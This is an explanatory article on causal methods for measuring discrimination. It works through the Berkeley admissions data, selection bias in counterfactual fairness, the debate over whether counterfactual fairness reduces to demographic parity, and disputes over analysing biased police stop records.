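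This was because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated that the departments would have admitted 1,433 women in total if each had treated both sexes alike. The departments actually admitted 60 more. The researchers found a small bias in favour of women and concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against them.

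The first assumption they stated for this comparison is that men and women who apply to the same field do not differ in qualifications or promise. They had no practical way to test it, and they conceded that men and women were not equally prepared for every field, particularly fields with a mathematics prerequisite.

A hidden confounder can break this assumption even if the men and women in the whole applicant pool are equally qualified. For example, Department A, the largest in the public dataset, admitted 89 of 108 women (82%) and 512 of 825 men (62%), according to the counts in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The department may have favoured women, or the few women who applied to a department dominated by men may have been unusually well prepared. In the second case, it could have favoured men and still produced these figures.

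The statistician William Kruskal made this objection to Bickel in an exchange published in 1977. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount it and say that most later work on the example ignored it. Kruskal's illustration used the applicant's state of residence as the hidden factor, and so does the made-up example below. In it, a university has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and half of each group live in the state.

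| Applicants | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1, in-state | 480 | 80% | 180 | 65% |
| Department 1, out-of-state | 320 | 30% | 20 | 15% |
| **Department 1, all** | 800 | 60% | 200 | 60% |
| Department 2, in-state | 20 | 70% | 320 | 55% |
| Department 2, out-of-state | 180 | 20% | 480 | 5% |
| **Department 2, all** | 200 | 25% | 800 | 25% |

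Overall, the university admits 53% of men and 32% of women. Each department is 15 percentage points less likely to admit a woman than a man with the same residency status. But each department's total admission rates for men and women are equal, because a larger share of its female applicants live in the state and benefit from the preference for residents. These equal rates make the university's overall gap seem to result only from most women applying to the more selective department, as at Berkeley.

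### What the 2025 tests can reject

Bhadane and colleagues ask what we can infer from the Berkeley data if department choice and admission may share a hidden cause. They still assume that sex shares no hidden cause with either one and that selection has not distorted the data.

Their test uses inequalities that Judea Pearl published in 1995 for *instrumental variables*, variables that affect an outcome only through a treatment. If sex has no direct effect on admission, it is an instrument and department choice is the treatment.

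The reasoning goes as follows. Pick one department and suppose that it ignores sex. Each applicant then has a fixed result that they would get there, whether or not they apply. Since sex is unrelated to the hidden factors, the share who would get in is the same among all men as among all women. Call it q. The men who apply there and get in can make up at most a share q of all male applicants, and the women who apply there and are turned away at most 1 − q of all female applicants. So for every department,

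P(applies there and gets in | man) + P(applies there and is rejected | woman) ≤ 1,

and the same holds with the sexes swapped.

If the data clearly violate one of these inequalities, no hidden cause of department choice and admission can explain the violation. Suppose 90% of men and 90% of women apply to one department, which admits 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Then 72% of all men apply there and are admitted, while 72% of all women apply there and are rejected. These shares add up to 144%, which exceeds the limit of 100%. Under the assumptions, sex must then have a direct effect on admission. Without those assumptions, the violation might instead come from a hidden common cause of sex and admission.

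Satisfying the inequalities doesn't establish fairness. Bhadane and colleagues prove that whenever the inequalities hold, some model with no direct effect fits the data perfectly. Because models with a direct effect may fit equally well, the researchers call fairness "undecidable" in that case. The made-up university passes the test, with a largest sum of 65%, although both of its departments discriminate.

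The Berkeley data also satisfy the inequalities. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the counts from the six largest departments, and none violated an inequality. The largest sum is about 26%, in department C: 4.5% of all the men applied there and got in, and 21.3% of all the women applied there and were rejected.

Department C would have passed the test whatever its admissions decisions. Only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there, so even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been 44%. The other five departments drew smaller combined shares, so they could not have failed either. The departments passed because applicants were spread widely across them, which is no evidence that they were fair.

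Bhadane and colleagues also give a range for the direct effect in each department. With the Berkeley counts, being a woman could have changed an applicant's chance of admission to department C by anything from −81 to +74 percentage points.

"No direct effect" can mean that the graph has no arrow from sex to admission, that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, or that changing everyone's sex leaves each department's admission rate the same. These definitions are not equivalent, but with observational data all three lead to the same test, so a more demanding definition would not have settled the Berkeley case.

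Bhadane and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a process that satisfies Kusner and colleagues' original definition of counterfactual fairness must admit men and women at equal overall rates. Berkeley did not, so we can conclude that its admissions failed that definition even with the confounder hidden. We can still estimate the total effect of sex from the data, as we could in the linear example, but not the part that bypasses department choice.

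Allowing for a hidden confounder can also undo a finding of unfairness. Bhadane and colleagues apply the test to 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university, which awarded a cum laude distinction to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike the gap at Berkeley, this one remains when men and women in the same field are compared. An analyst who assumes no hidden confounder would conclude that the awards were unfair. If a hidden cause may affect both field and award, the verdict is again "undecidable", at least from data on sex, field and award alone.

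### When the control variable carries the discrimination

The errors described so far come from leaving a variable out, which statisticians call *omitted variable bias*. The opposite mistake, *included variable bias*, is adjusting for a variable through which the discrimination operates.

Suppose a firm employs equally able men and women but promotes 60% of the men and only 30% of the women to manager. Managers earn $100,000 and everyone else earns $60,000, regardless of sex. Men therefore earn $84,000 on average and women $72,000. An analyst who compares men and women of the same rank finds no pay gap, because the discrimination is in promotions.

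Department choice at Berkeley may be a variable of this kind. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women's "socialization and education" had steered them toward crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that accounts of the example often leave this out, and argues that the reasons men and women chose different departments can still make the outcome unfair. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also calls the question of discrimination at Berkeley "far from resolved". If women avoided a department because it had a reputation for treating them badly, comparing its admission rates for men and women would not reveal this.

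Adding controls therefore does not always make an audit more reliable. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, controlling for everything allows like-for-like comparisons and isolates direct discrimination, but it also explains away inequality. The right controls depend on which effect the analyst wants to measure.

Both mistakes can occur in the same regression. Suppose the firm promotes fewer women because it holds them to a higher standard, and pay also rises with ability, which the analyst cannot see. The women who become managers are then more able on average than the men who do, so comparing pay among managers shows an advantage for women, even though the firm's only unequal treatment is against them.

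An analyst who wants to know how the firm treats women overall should not control for rank. To find out whether the firm pays men and women of the same rank fairly, the analyst must control for rank and for everything that affects both rank and pay. If ability is unmeasured, the analyst can still answer the first question, because the men and women the firm employs are equally able, but cannot answer the second.

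## What goes wrong when the data contain only selected people?

Selection can create a group difference that does not exist in the population. Suppose two independent fair coin tosses determine each person's group membership A and whether they are talented, so A has no effect on talent. Now suppose that people enter the data if they are talented or in group 1.

| | Talented | Not talented |
|---|---|---|
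| Group 0 | 25% of people, in the data | 25% of people, left out |
| Group 1 | 25% of people, in the data | 25% of people, in the data |

Everyone from group 0 in the data is talented, but only half of those from group 1 are. Selection is a collider because A and talent both cause it. An analyst who ignores selection estimates that moving someone from group 0 to group 1 lowers their chance of being talented by 50 percentage points. The true effect is zero, and a larger sample selected the same way would give the same wrong answer.

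The error carries over to the fairness correction. Because A does not affect talent, a predictor that outputs talent is counterfactually fair. The analyst rejects it, believing that half of the group 0 members would have lacked talent in group 1. In the fitted model, a noise term U determines whether a person would be talented in group 1. For group 1 members, U equals their observed talent. For group 0 members, the data contain no information about U, so a predictor based on U has to guess at random with even odds. The resulting predictor, meant to be fair, gives a talented person a positive prediction every time in group 1 but only half the time in group 0.

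### Ignorability under selection

Fawkes and colleagues work out when this happens in general. They start from assumptions that favour causal fairness. A is birth sex, the population is a whole country, and a true causal model with independent noise describes everyone in it. X*(a) denotes the features a person would truly have had if born with sex a, and it is independent of A in the population. A missing feature counts as a value, so a person who never went to college has an "empty" GPA.

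An analyst sees only people with S = 1 and fits a model of the usual kind, in which the noise terms are independent and A shares no causes with anything else. Fawkes and colleagues prove that some model of this kind has the true counterfactuals if and only if

X*(a) ⊥ A | S = 1, for every a.

They call this *ignorability under selection*, because it requires ignorability among the people in the data rather than in the whole population.

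Every model of the usual kind generates counterfactuals that are independent of A, so none can match true counterfactuals that depend on A. Conversely, if the true counterfactuals are independent of A among the selected people, the analyst can use those counterfactuals as the model's noise. The model's equation then returns the X*(a) for each person's actual A.

In the coin example, X*(0) and X*(1) both equal talent. Talent is more common among selected people from group 0, so the condition fails and no model of the usual kind can be right.

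Fawkes and colleagues also consider law school applicants in the 1950s. Most men who went to college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have no GPA in that counterfactual. A model fitted only to applicants still predicts a GPA and an LSAT score for each of these men as a woman.

### A fairness condition on selection itself

Ignorability under selection is equivalent to a condition on how people enter the data. Take a person in group a with features x. Let p be their chance of entering the data, and p′ the chance they would have had in another group, a′. Let r and r′ be the shares of groups a and a′ that enter. The condition is that, for every such person and every other group,

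p / r = p′ / r′.

Without the denominators, this condition would be counterfactual fairness applied to selection, meaning that a person's chance of entering the data would not change with their sex. The denominators allow one group to enter at a higher rate, as long as changing group multiplies everyone's chance by the same factor. A survey that randomly samples 2% of men and 1% of women satisfies the condition.

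To derive it, let f be the share of group a with X*(a) = x, which for this group simply means having features x. By Bayes' rule, these people's share of everyone selected from group a is

f · p / r.

Let f′ be the share of group a′ who would have had features x if they had been in group a, and let q be their chance of selection. These people make up f′ · q / r′ of everyone selected from group a′. Ignorability under selection implies that this share equals the corresponding share for group a, and ignorability in the population implies that f equals f′. Cancelling f and f′ leaves p / r = q / r′.

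The last step replaces q with p′. In the population model, people in group a′ who would have had features x in group a are as likely to be selected as people in group a with features x would be if they were in group a′.

For a talented person in group 0 of the coin example, the left side is 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the right side is 1 / 1 = 1. The sides differ because talented people in both groups always enter the data, but group 1 as a whole enters at twice the rate of group 0.

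### When the usual models remain valid

According to Fawkes and colleagues, anyone who uses a model of the usual kind should be able to defend one of three claims:

1. **There is no selection.** A census of the whole population would qualify.
2. **Selection does not connect A with the counterfactual features.** Random sampling qualifies. So does sampling that depends on A alone, like the survey above.
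3. **The connections exist but cancel exactly.** Selection then happens to satisfy the scaled fairness condition.

The second claim fails when selection depends on features that A affects, or on A and other features together. S is then a collider or a consequence of one, so looking only at people with S = 1 links A to X*(a). The third claim requires a violation of faithfulness, and Fawkes and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify assuming one in a fairness setting.

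This argument had a gap. A graph that contains both X and X*(a) has deterministic relationships, because the two are equal whenever A = a, and in such graphs an open path does not always allow dependence. *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Fawkes, 2025) closes the gap with an example. Let A and U be independent fair coins, let X = 1 when they differ, and select only people with X = 1. Everyone selected from group 0 then has X*(0) = 1, and everyone selected from group 1 has X*(0) = 0, so A completely determines X*(0) among the selected people. One such example is enough to show that almost all discrete models with this graph have some dependence.

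The law school data meet none of the three conditions. Law school applicants are not the whole population, their GPA and LSAT scores affect whether they apply, and nothing suggests an exact balance. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to trust counterfactuals from the usual models of these data.

### A test that can reject these models

The scaled condition has a consequence that analysts can sometimes check. The chance p′ that a person would have entered the data in the other group cannot exceed 1, so ignorability under selection requires

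p ≤ r / r′.

The right side is the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. An analyst can calculate it without knowing either rate, because Bayes' rule turns it into

[P(A = a | S = 1) / P(A = a′ | S = 1)] · [P(A = a′) / P(A = a)].

Calculating the threshold requires only each group's share of the data and of the population. If the chance of selection for people in group a with some features x is above this threshold, no model of the usual kind has the correct counterfactuals.

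Fawkes and colleagues calculate the threshold for women in three datasets, using World Bank population figures. The last column below shows the threshold recalculated from the shares they give.

| Dataset | Women in the data | Women in the population | Threshold in their table | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Law school | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.753 | 0.789 |
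| German Credit | 31% | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.421 |

For Adult, the calculation is (0.33 / 0.67) × (0.491 / 0.509) = 0.475. The paper's main text gives 0.477, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. The law school figures differ more, with 0.753 in the table and 0.789 in the appendix. The population share may be the reason. The appendix puts women at 50.9% of the US population in 1994 but 49.7% in 1998, an implausible fall in four years. With the 1994 shares, the law school threshold would be 0.752.

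Adult violates the inequality because fixed rules determined who entered it. Its creators took people from a 1994 census database and kept those who met conditions such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman in the database who met all the conditions was selected with probability 1, well above 0.475. Women entered at less than half the rate of men, so under the scaled condition, being male would have to multiply this woman's chance by about 2.1, giving an impossible probability of 210%.

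The argument depends on which population the analyst means. The Adult dataset contains 48,842 people, so hardly any American woman was certain to be in it. The certainty applies to women already in the census database. The argument therefore works if the database is the population, or at least resembles a random sample of the country.

Passing the test is weak evidence against selection bias. In the coin example, talented people from group 0 enter the data with probability 1, above the threshold of 0.5, so the test detects the problem. If the analyst receives only a random tenth of the selected people, that probability falls to 0.1, but the threshold stays at 0.5 because both groups' rates fall by the same factor. The data now pass, although the false effect of group on talent is as large as before. For the law school and German Credit data, Fawkes and colleagues report thresholds but do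 not identify any women whose chance of selection exceeds them.

The failure on Adult affects path-specific methods as well as counterfactual fairness. Nabi and Shpitser, and later Chiappa, tested such methods on this dataset, but Fawkes and colleagues point out that it does not meet the conditions needed to identify path-specific effects.

### What such a predictor does achieve

Suppose an analyst fits a model of the usual kind anyway and builds a predictor Ŷ that is counterfactually fair according to it. Fawkes and colleagues prove that Ŷ satisfies demographic parity among the selected people. Within the fitted model, and among people with S = 1,

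P(Ŷ | A = a′) = P(Ŷ(a′) | A = a′) = P(Ŷ(a′) | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) | A = a) = P(Ŷ | A = a).

The first and last equalities hold because a person's actual prediction is the one under their actual A. The second follows from the model's ignorability. The third follows from averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over the features of people in group a.

If the model's counterfactuals are wrong, the predictor may achieve only demographic parity on the selected data. For example, the coin-tossing predictor above gives positive predictions to half of each group in the data, but treats equally talented people differently.

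Being truly counterfactually fair can require a predictor to give positive predictions at different rates across groups. The predictor that outputs talent is counterfactually fair, yet it gives positive predictions to 100% of the selected people in group 0 and 50% in group 1. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, under their population model, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity on the selected data if and only if ignorability under selection holds.

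The fitted model's counterfactuals might instead describe people who would have entered the data under either value of A, which could still be useful. But nobody can tell who those people are. When patients die during a medical trial, researchers likewise cannot tell which patients would have survived both with and without the treatment.

Alternatively, the counterfactual may change a person's sex only at the moment of application. Fawkes and colleagues argue that GPA and LSAT scores already exist by then, so an analyst should switch the recorded sex without changing the scores.

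### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the latent variables are independent of A, and acknowledge that Fawkes and colleagues had shown this independently a few months earlier. Their converse claim, that one can turn a predictor with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one, is the controversial part.

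They relabel the original predictor's output as a latent variable u and define a new predictor that outputs u. Demographic parity makes u independent of A. In the new causal model, changing A leaves u unchanged, so the prediction stays the same.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original counterfactual fairness paper, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real background cause. Silva's counterexample uses a test score that is normally distributed in each group. The predictor is the number of standard deviations between a person's score and their group's mean, so its distribution is the same in both groups.

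Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person would have in group 0 and the score they would have in group 1. For a group 0 member with a prediction of 1, the counterfactual prediction has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, the counterfactual prediction is also 1 and the predictor is fair, but if ρ = 0.5, it has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. The sign-flipping equation for LSAT scores discussed earlier corresponds to ρ = −1. As in that case, even a randomised experiment could not reveal ρ.

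Silva is right that the criteria are not equivalent when the causal model is fixed. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start with only a predictor and "can build a causal model of our choice". Their theorem is better read as a warning that an analyst who may choose the model after choosing the predictor can make any predictor with demographic parity look counterfactually fair.

They also report that, on the law school data and two other datasets, two simple methods for demographic parity beat three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects to the comparison, partly because their version of the original paper's Level 1 is really fairness through unawareness.

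Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that statistical independence between A and a decision doesn't determine how A affects each person's decision. Suppose a lender approves exactly half of each group and A is as good as random. These approval rates are compatible with everyone getting the same decision in either group, with everyone's decision reversing if their group changed (half from approval to rejection and half the other way), and with anything in between. They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function of the features is counterfactually fair only if it ignores every feature that A affects, so it must be constant if A affects all of them.

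*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result and uses it to argue against counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* proves the narrower claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same inferred ability. It avoids Silva's unknown correlation by defining the counterfactual person as someone with the same ability and newly drawn noise. The result therefore depends on the model capturing everything that should carry over from the actual world to the counterfactual one.

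### An applicant with a disability

Silva praises Fawkes and colleagues' work on selection but disputes one of their examples, a law school applicant with a disability that halves the hours they can study. Anyone who reaches the application stage despite this is probably exceptional, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that the usual model would treat the person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers that a counterfactually fair predictor can use the scores a person would have with and without the disability. If the disability never raises a score, a predictor that does this ranks a disabled applicant at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score.

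A made-up example suggests that both are right. Suppose that, without the disability, one third of people would score 150 on the LSAT, one third 160 and one third 170. The disability lowers a person's score by 10, and only people who score at least 155 apply. Non-disabled applicants score 160 or 170, averaging 165. The only disabled applicants are those who would have scored 170 without the disability, and they score 160.

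An analyst who sees only applicants estimates that the disability lowers scores by 5 points, and so raises a disabled applicant's score from 160 to 165. As Silva says, this puts the person above a non-disabled applicant who scored 160. But as Fawkes and colleagues say, 165 is also just the average for non-disabled applicants. The true counterfactual score is 170, so because of selection the analyst corrects for only half of the 10-point disadvantage.

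### The type of selection determines the matching metric

If selection can break the link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity, counterfactual fairness may correspond to another group metric instead. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) match it with a different metric in each of three settings.

| Source of bias | Matching metric | What the metric requires |
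|---|---|---|
| Measurement error in the outcome that depends on A | Demographic parity | Equal prediction rates in each group |
| Selection on A and the outcome | Equalised odds | Equal prediction rates among people with the same outcome |
| Selection on A and the predictors | Calibration | Equal outcome rates among people with the same prediction |

In the coin example, let talent be the outcome, and add a test that 80% of talented people and 20% of the others pass, whatever their group. Predicting that everyone who passes is talented is counterfactually fair because A does not affect the test.

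If people enter the data when they are talented or in group 1, then 80% of the selected people in group 0 pass, compared with 50% in group 1. Demographic parity fails. But among talented people the pass rate is 80% in both groups, as equalised odds requires. (The data contain no untalented people from group 0, so there is no second comparison to make.)

Now suppose the data include only people who pass the test or are in group 1. Everyone selected from group 0 passes, compared with 50% of group 1, so demographic parity fails again. Equalised odds fails too, because all the selected talented people in group 0 pass, but only 80% of those in group 1 do. Calibration holds because, in both groups, 80% of those who pass are talented.

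Anthis and Veitch test the correspondence on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute and simulated bias. When selection depends on the outcome, their counterfactually fair model has an equalised odds gap of 0.002 and a demographic parity gap of 0.132. When selection depends on the predictors, the calibration gap is 0.004 and the demographic parity gap is 0.143. They also prove that when selection depends on the predictors, the most accurate counterfactually fair model in the biased data is the most accurate of all models in the unselected population. The same holds when selection depends on the outcome, if the outcome rate is the same in the biased data and the unselected population.

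These results need strong assumptions. The protected attribute A must share no hidden causes with the features or outcome, and its association with the outcome must be "purely spurious", meaning that A does not affect the outcome. The law school model of Kusner and colleagues violates the second assumption because race affects the outcome, first-year grades.

Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which matters most for the claim that meeting the metric is enough for counterfactual fairness. They suggest enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group metrics. But a tool that adjusts predictions until a metric holds may produce the kind of cancellation that faithfulness rules out, as Silva argues about predictors built to satisfy demographic parity. The metrics are therefore safer for rejecting a claim of counterfactual fairness than for establishing one.

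An analyst must also know what drove selection, because a metric that holds in the selected data may fail in the full population. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study the best possible predictor that uses both A and the features. If selection depends only on A or only on the features, the predictor's scores remain accurate for every group in the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, the scores become inaccurate, but a given score still means the same risk in each group. If selection depends on the outcome together with A or the features, the same score can mean different risks in different groups. The analyst needs outside information about who is missing to tell which case applies.

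## Can police records reveal discrimination if the stops are biased?

Police records include the people officers stop but not the people they see and leave alone. If officers stop Black people more readily than white people, race affects who enters the records, so comparing police use of force by race among stopped people conditions on a collider. Researchers disagree about what such a comparison can still show.

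A made-up example illustrates most of the dispute. Officers encounter 100 white and 100 Black civilians, where an encounter means any sighting. In each group, 10 encounters are serious, such as an assault in progress, and officers stop all 10 people and use force on 5. They also stop 30 Black people for trivial reasons and use force on 3, but they don't stop white people who behave the same way.

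| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Serious stops (uses of force) | 10 (5) | 10 (5) |
| Trivial stops (uses of force) | 0 (0) | 30 (3) |
| Force per stop | 50% | 20% |
| Force per encounter | 5% | 8% |

Police seem much harsher toward white people when force is counted per stop, but they use force on Black people more often per encounter. The three extra cases all come from stops that would not have happened to a white person. An analyst who has only the police records can calculate force per stop but not per encounter.

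### Who would police have stopped either way?

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, sort encounters by how the officer would treat a civilian of each race. The officer would stop a civilian of either race in an *always-stop* encounter, only a minority civilian in a *racial stop*, and neither in a *never-stop* encounter. Statisticians call such groups principal strata. In the example, 10 of every 100 encounters are always-stop, 30 are racial stops and 60 are never-stop. Nobody can tell which type a particular stop of a Black civilian belongs to, because nobody sees how the officer would have treated a white person in the same situation.

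The counterfactual here replaces the civilian with someone of another race who is behaving the same way at the same place and time. It therefore leaves out earlier discrimination, such as a decision to send more officers to Black neighbourhoods.

Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Police use no force without a recorded stop.
- Officers never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if that person had belonged to a minority.
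- For civilians of the same race, force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in racial stops.
- Among encounters with the same recorded circumstances, race is as good as randomly assigned.

Under the second assumption, every white stop is an always-stop encounter, so white stops reveal how often police use force on white people in such encounters. (*Post-treatment problems* (2025) uses the same step in a hypothetical example about drivers.) In the example this rate is 50%. Now let ρ be the share of Black stops that are racial stops, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. If white people had taken the place of the 40 stopped Black people, police would have stopped only a quarter of them and used force on half of that quarter. The effect of race among stopped Black people is therefore

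20% − (1 − 0.75) × 50% = 7.5 percentage points,

or 3 uses of force in 40 stops. The simple comparison of stops gives −30 points.

For all 50 recorded stops, of both races, the same information gives only a range for the average effect of race. The analyst also has to work out how often police would have used force on the 10 stopped white people had they been Black. The records show that police used force in 8 of the 40 Black stops, but not how many of those 8 were among the 10 serious Black stops. If force was equally common in both types of stop, the rate for the white people had they been Black is 20%. If all 8 cases were serious stops, it is 80%. The average effect therefore lies between 0 and 12 percentage points, and the true value in the example is 6.

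Knox and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the simple comparison understates discrimination whenever there are any racial stops, except in the unrealistic case where police never use force on white people. Adding control variables does not fix this. Suppose the records include whether each stop was serious. The analyst finds that police used force in 50% of serious stops in both groups, but has no trivial stops of white people to compare with those of Black people, so the three extra uses of force drop out of the analysis.

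### The New York stop data

The economist Roland Fryer studied these questions in a 2019 paper that used, among other sources, New York's records of about 5 million pedestrian stops from 2003 to 2013. According to Knox and colleagues, Fryer reported racial bias in lesser uses of force but none in lethal encounters. He argued that regression recovers the effect of race if race is "as good as randomly assigned" once the analyst controls for the circumstances.

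Knox and colleagues reanalysed data on non-lethal force, in which police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. The conventional method implies that about 10% of these cases, or 75,000, would not have happened to a white person. The corrected estimate is 39%, or about 307,000. For handcuffing, the correction raises the estimated number of discriminatory cases from about 10,000 to 56,000.

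Nearly all of this increase comes from ρ, the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white person. If 10% of force against minority civilians looks discriminatory before the correction, then police used force on stopped white people about 90% as often as on comparable minority civilians. If ρ is 0.32, only 68% of the minority stops would still have happened had the civilians been white, and so would roughly 68% × 90% = 61% of the force. The other 39% is discriminatory. With ρ = 0.10, the discriminatory share would have been 19%.

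The stop records themselves barely restrict ρ, the share of stops of Black people that were racial stops, so Knox and colleagues take it from two earlier studies. One found more stops of Black people than precinct, suspected crime and past arrest rates could explain, which implies that ρ is about 32%. The other found that stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than stops of similar Black people, which implies that ρ is at least 34%. Knox and colleagues regard both figures as conservative. For example, past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination, in which case controlling for them hides some of it.

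Knox and colleagues found a separate problem in Fryer's analysis of more severe force. The analysis dropped every stop in which police used some force, but less than the level under study. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force from the data. Knox and colleagues put these stops back and counted them as cases without severe force.

Their own article needed corrections too. A later *Corrigendum* concerns the values of ρ behind a table of effects per 1,000 encounters, and an *Erratum* corrects a sentence about one result in that table. The totals given here do not come from that table.

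### Discrimination at a later decision

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that biased selection does not necessarily invalidate a study of later decisions. Their main example is a prosecutor deciding from a file whether to charge an arrested person. The arrest happens after the police officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. An analyst can therefore take the arrest as given and ask how the prosecutor's decision would change if the file described a person of another race.

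Let Z be race as the prosecutor perceives it, Y(z) the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives race z, X the recorded facts of the case, and S = 1 for people whom police arrested. The quantity of interest is

E[Y(Black) − Y(white) | S = 1].

Gaebler and colleagues show that ordinary data on arrested people identify it under *subset ignorability*,

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, S = 1,

together with *overlap*, which requires every type of case to include people of both races. In words, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. This resembles the condition that Fawkes and colleagues place on selected data, but it applies only within groups of similar cases and only to the later decision.

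Suppose police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, so that the evidence is strong in 50% of Black arrests and 80% of white arrests. The prosecutor charges 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, regardless of race. As a result, 50% of the Black people arrested are charged, compared with 68% of the white people. If the analyst can see the strength of the evidence and compares cases of equal strength, the estimated effect of race on the prosecutor's decisions is zero, which is correct even though the arrests were discriminatory.

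Gaebler and colleagues used simulated data to test whether discrimination by a prosecutor can be measured when the arrests are also discriminatory. When the analyst had everything the prosecutor saw, 94 to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, however biased the arrests were. When the police officer's report was missing, 1 to 30% of the intervals did. In these simulations, the missing report made discrimination by the prosecutor look smaller than it was.

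Gaebler and colleagues then studied 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment, the estimated effect of being Black was −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.2. The data lacked some information that prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence. A missing factor as informative as the alleged offence could reverse the sign, which matters little for an estimate this close to zero. But in the most extreme case they considered, the true effect could exceed 13 points. They conclude that race had a limited effect on charging, which is reasonable if no missing factor is nearly as strong as in that case.

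The result does not show whether the arrests were fair. In the county's drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly the same rate, yet 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the population. If police arrest people unfairly, the charges will reflect that unfairness even when prosecutors treat everyone arrested the same way.

### Assumptions and questions

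Part of the dispute is about what to measure. The same 200 encounters in the policing example give very different answers:

| Quantity | Black minus white, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple difference in force per stop | −30 |
| Effect of race across all encounters | 3 |
| Effect across all recorded stops | 6 |
| Effect across recorded Black stops | 7.5 |
| Effect at the force decision, taking recorded stops as given | 0 if police would use force on 10% of white people stopped for trivial reasons; 6 if on none |

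Gaebler and colleagues study the kind of quantity in the last row. It can be zero even though three Black people experienced force that no white person would have, because it takes the trivial stops as given. More data would not settle whether an audit should count those three cases, because that depends on the audit's purpose. A city measuring how much harm its policing does to Black residents should count them, but a police academy deciding whether officers need training in how they use force during a stop might not.

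Knox and colleagues start their analysis when an officer sees a civilian, so they also take earlier events as given. Gaebler and colleagues note that this starting point has no special status, since officers may be patrolling a neighbourhood because of its racial composition.

Knox and colleagues argued that identifying the effect of race on the use of force after a stop requires an assumption about encounters with the same recorded features. Among these, police must use force at the same rate in stops made because of race as in stops they would make regardless of race. Gaebler and colleagues prove that their own weaker condition is enough, but that assigning race at random to encounters would not be enough by itself. In their counterexample, police arrest every Black person but only half of white people, and prosecutors charge everyone arrested. The records cannot show how prosecutors would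 treat the white people who are not arrested, so the effect of race on charging could be anywhere from 0 to 33 percentage points.

Knox and colleagues have the stronger case on the use of force. An officer's suspicion or sense of threat can lead to both the stop and the force, and the records do not reliably capture either feeling. If officers need more suspicion to stop a white person, then stopped white and Black people with identical records will differ in how threatening they seemed, and subset ignorability fails. The assumption is much more plausible for a prosecutor who works from a written file. Gaebler and colleagues concede that discrimination in police force is hard to measure when one officer decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, so the two papers conflict less than you would expect from their titles.

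### The effect among stops and the effect among encounters

In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) warn that the effect of race on police use of force among recorded stops may even have the opposite sign from the effect among all encounters. In one of their examples, 1% of encounters involve minority civilians. Officers would stop 10% of people regardless of race, 6% only if they belonged to a minority and 5% only if they were white. Once stopped, minority civilians face force 11% of the time and white civilians 10%.

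Both decisions disadvantage minorities on average, and across all encounters race raises their risk of force by 0.26 percentage points. But almost everyone in the records is white, and police stopped a third of them only because they were white. The average effect over recorded stops is about −2.6 points. (The note's figure is −0.0039 because it omits the division by the total weight, but the sign is right.) Knox and colleagues assume that officers never stop someone only for being white, which makes this reversal impossible.

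Zhao and colleagues prefer the ratio of the risks of force per encounter, which does not need that assumption. It equals the ratio of the risks per stop multiplied by a correction factor, which is the odds that a stopped person is Black divided by the odds that an encountered person is Black. In the policing example, the ratio per stop is 20%/50% = 0.4 and the factor is (40/10) / (100/100) = 4. Their product is 1.6, which matches 8%/5%.

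In New York, the ratio of force per stop was 1.29. The corrected ratio was 13.6 using census survey data on the metropolitan area as a proxy for encounters, and ranged from 16.7 to 32.3 using a national survey about contact with police.

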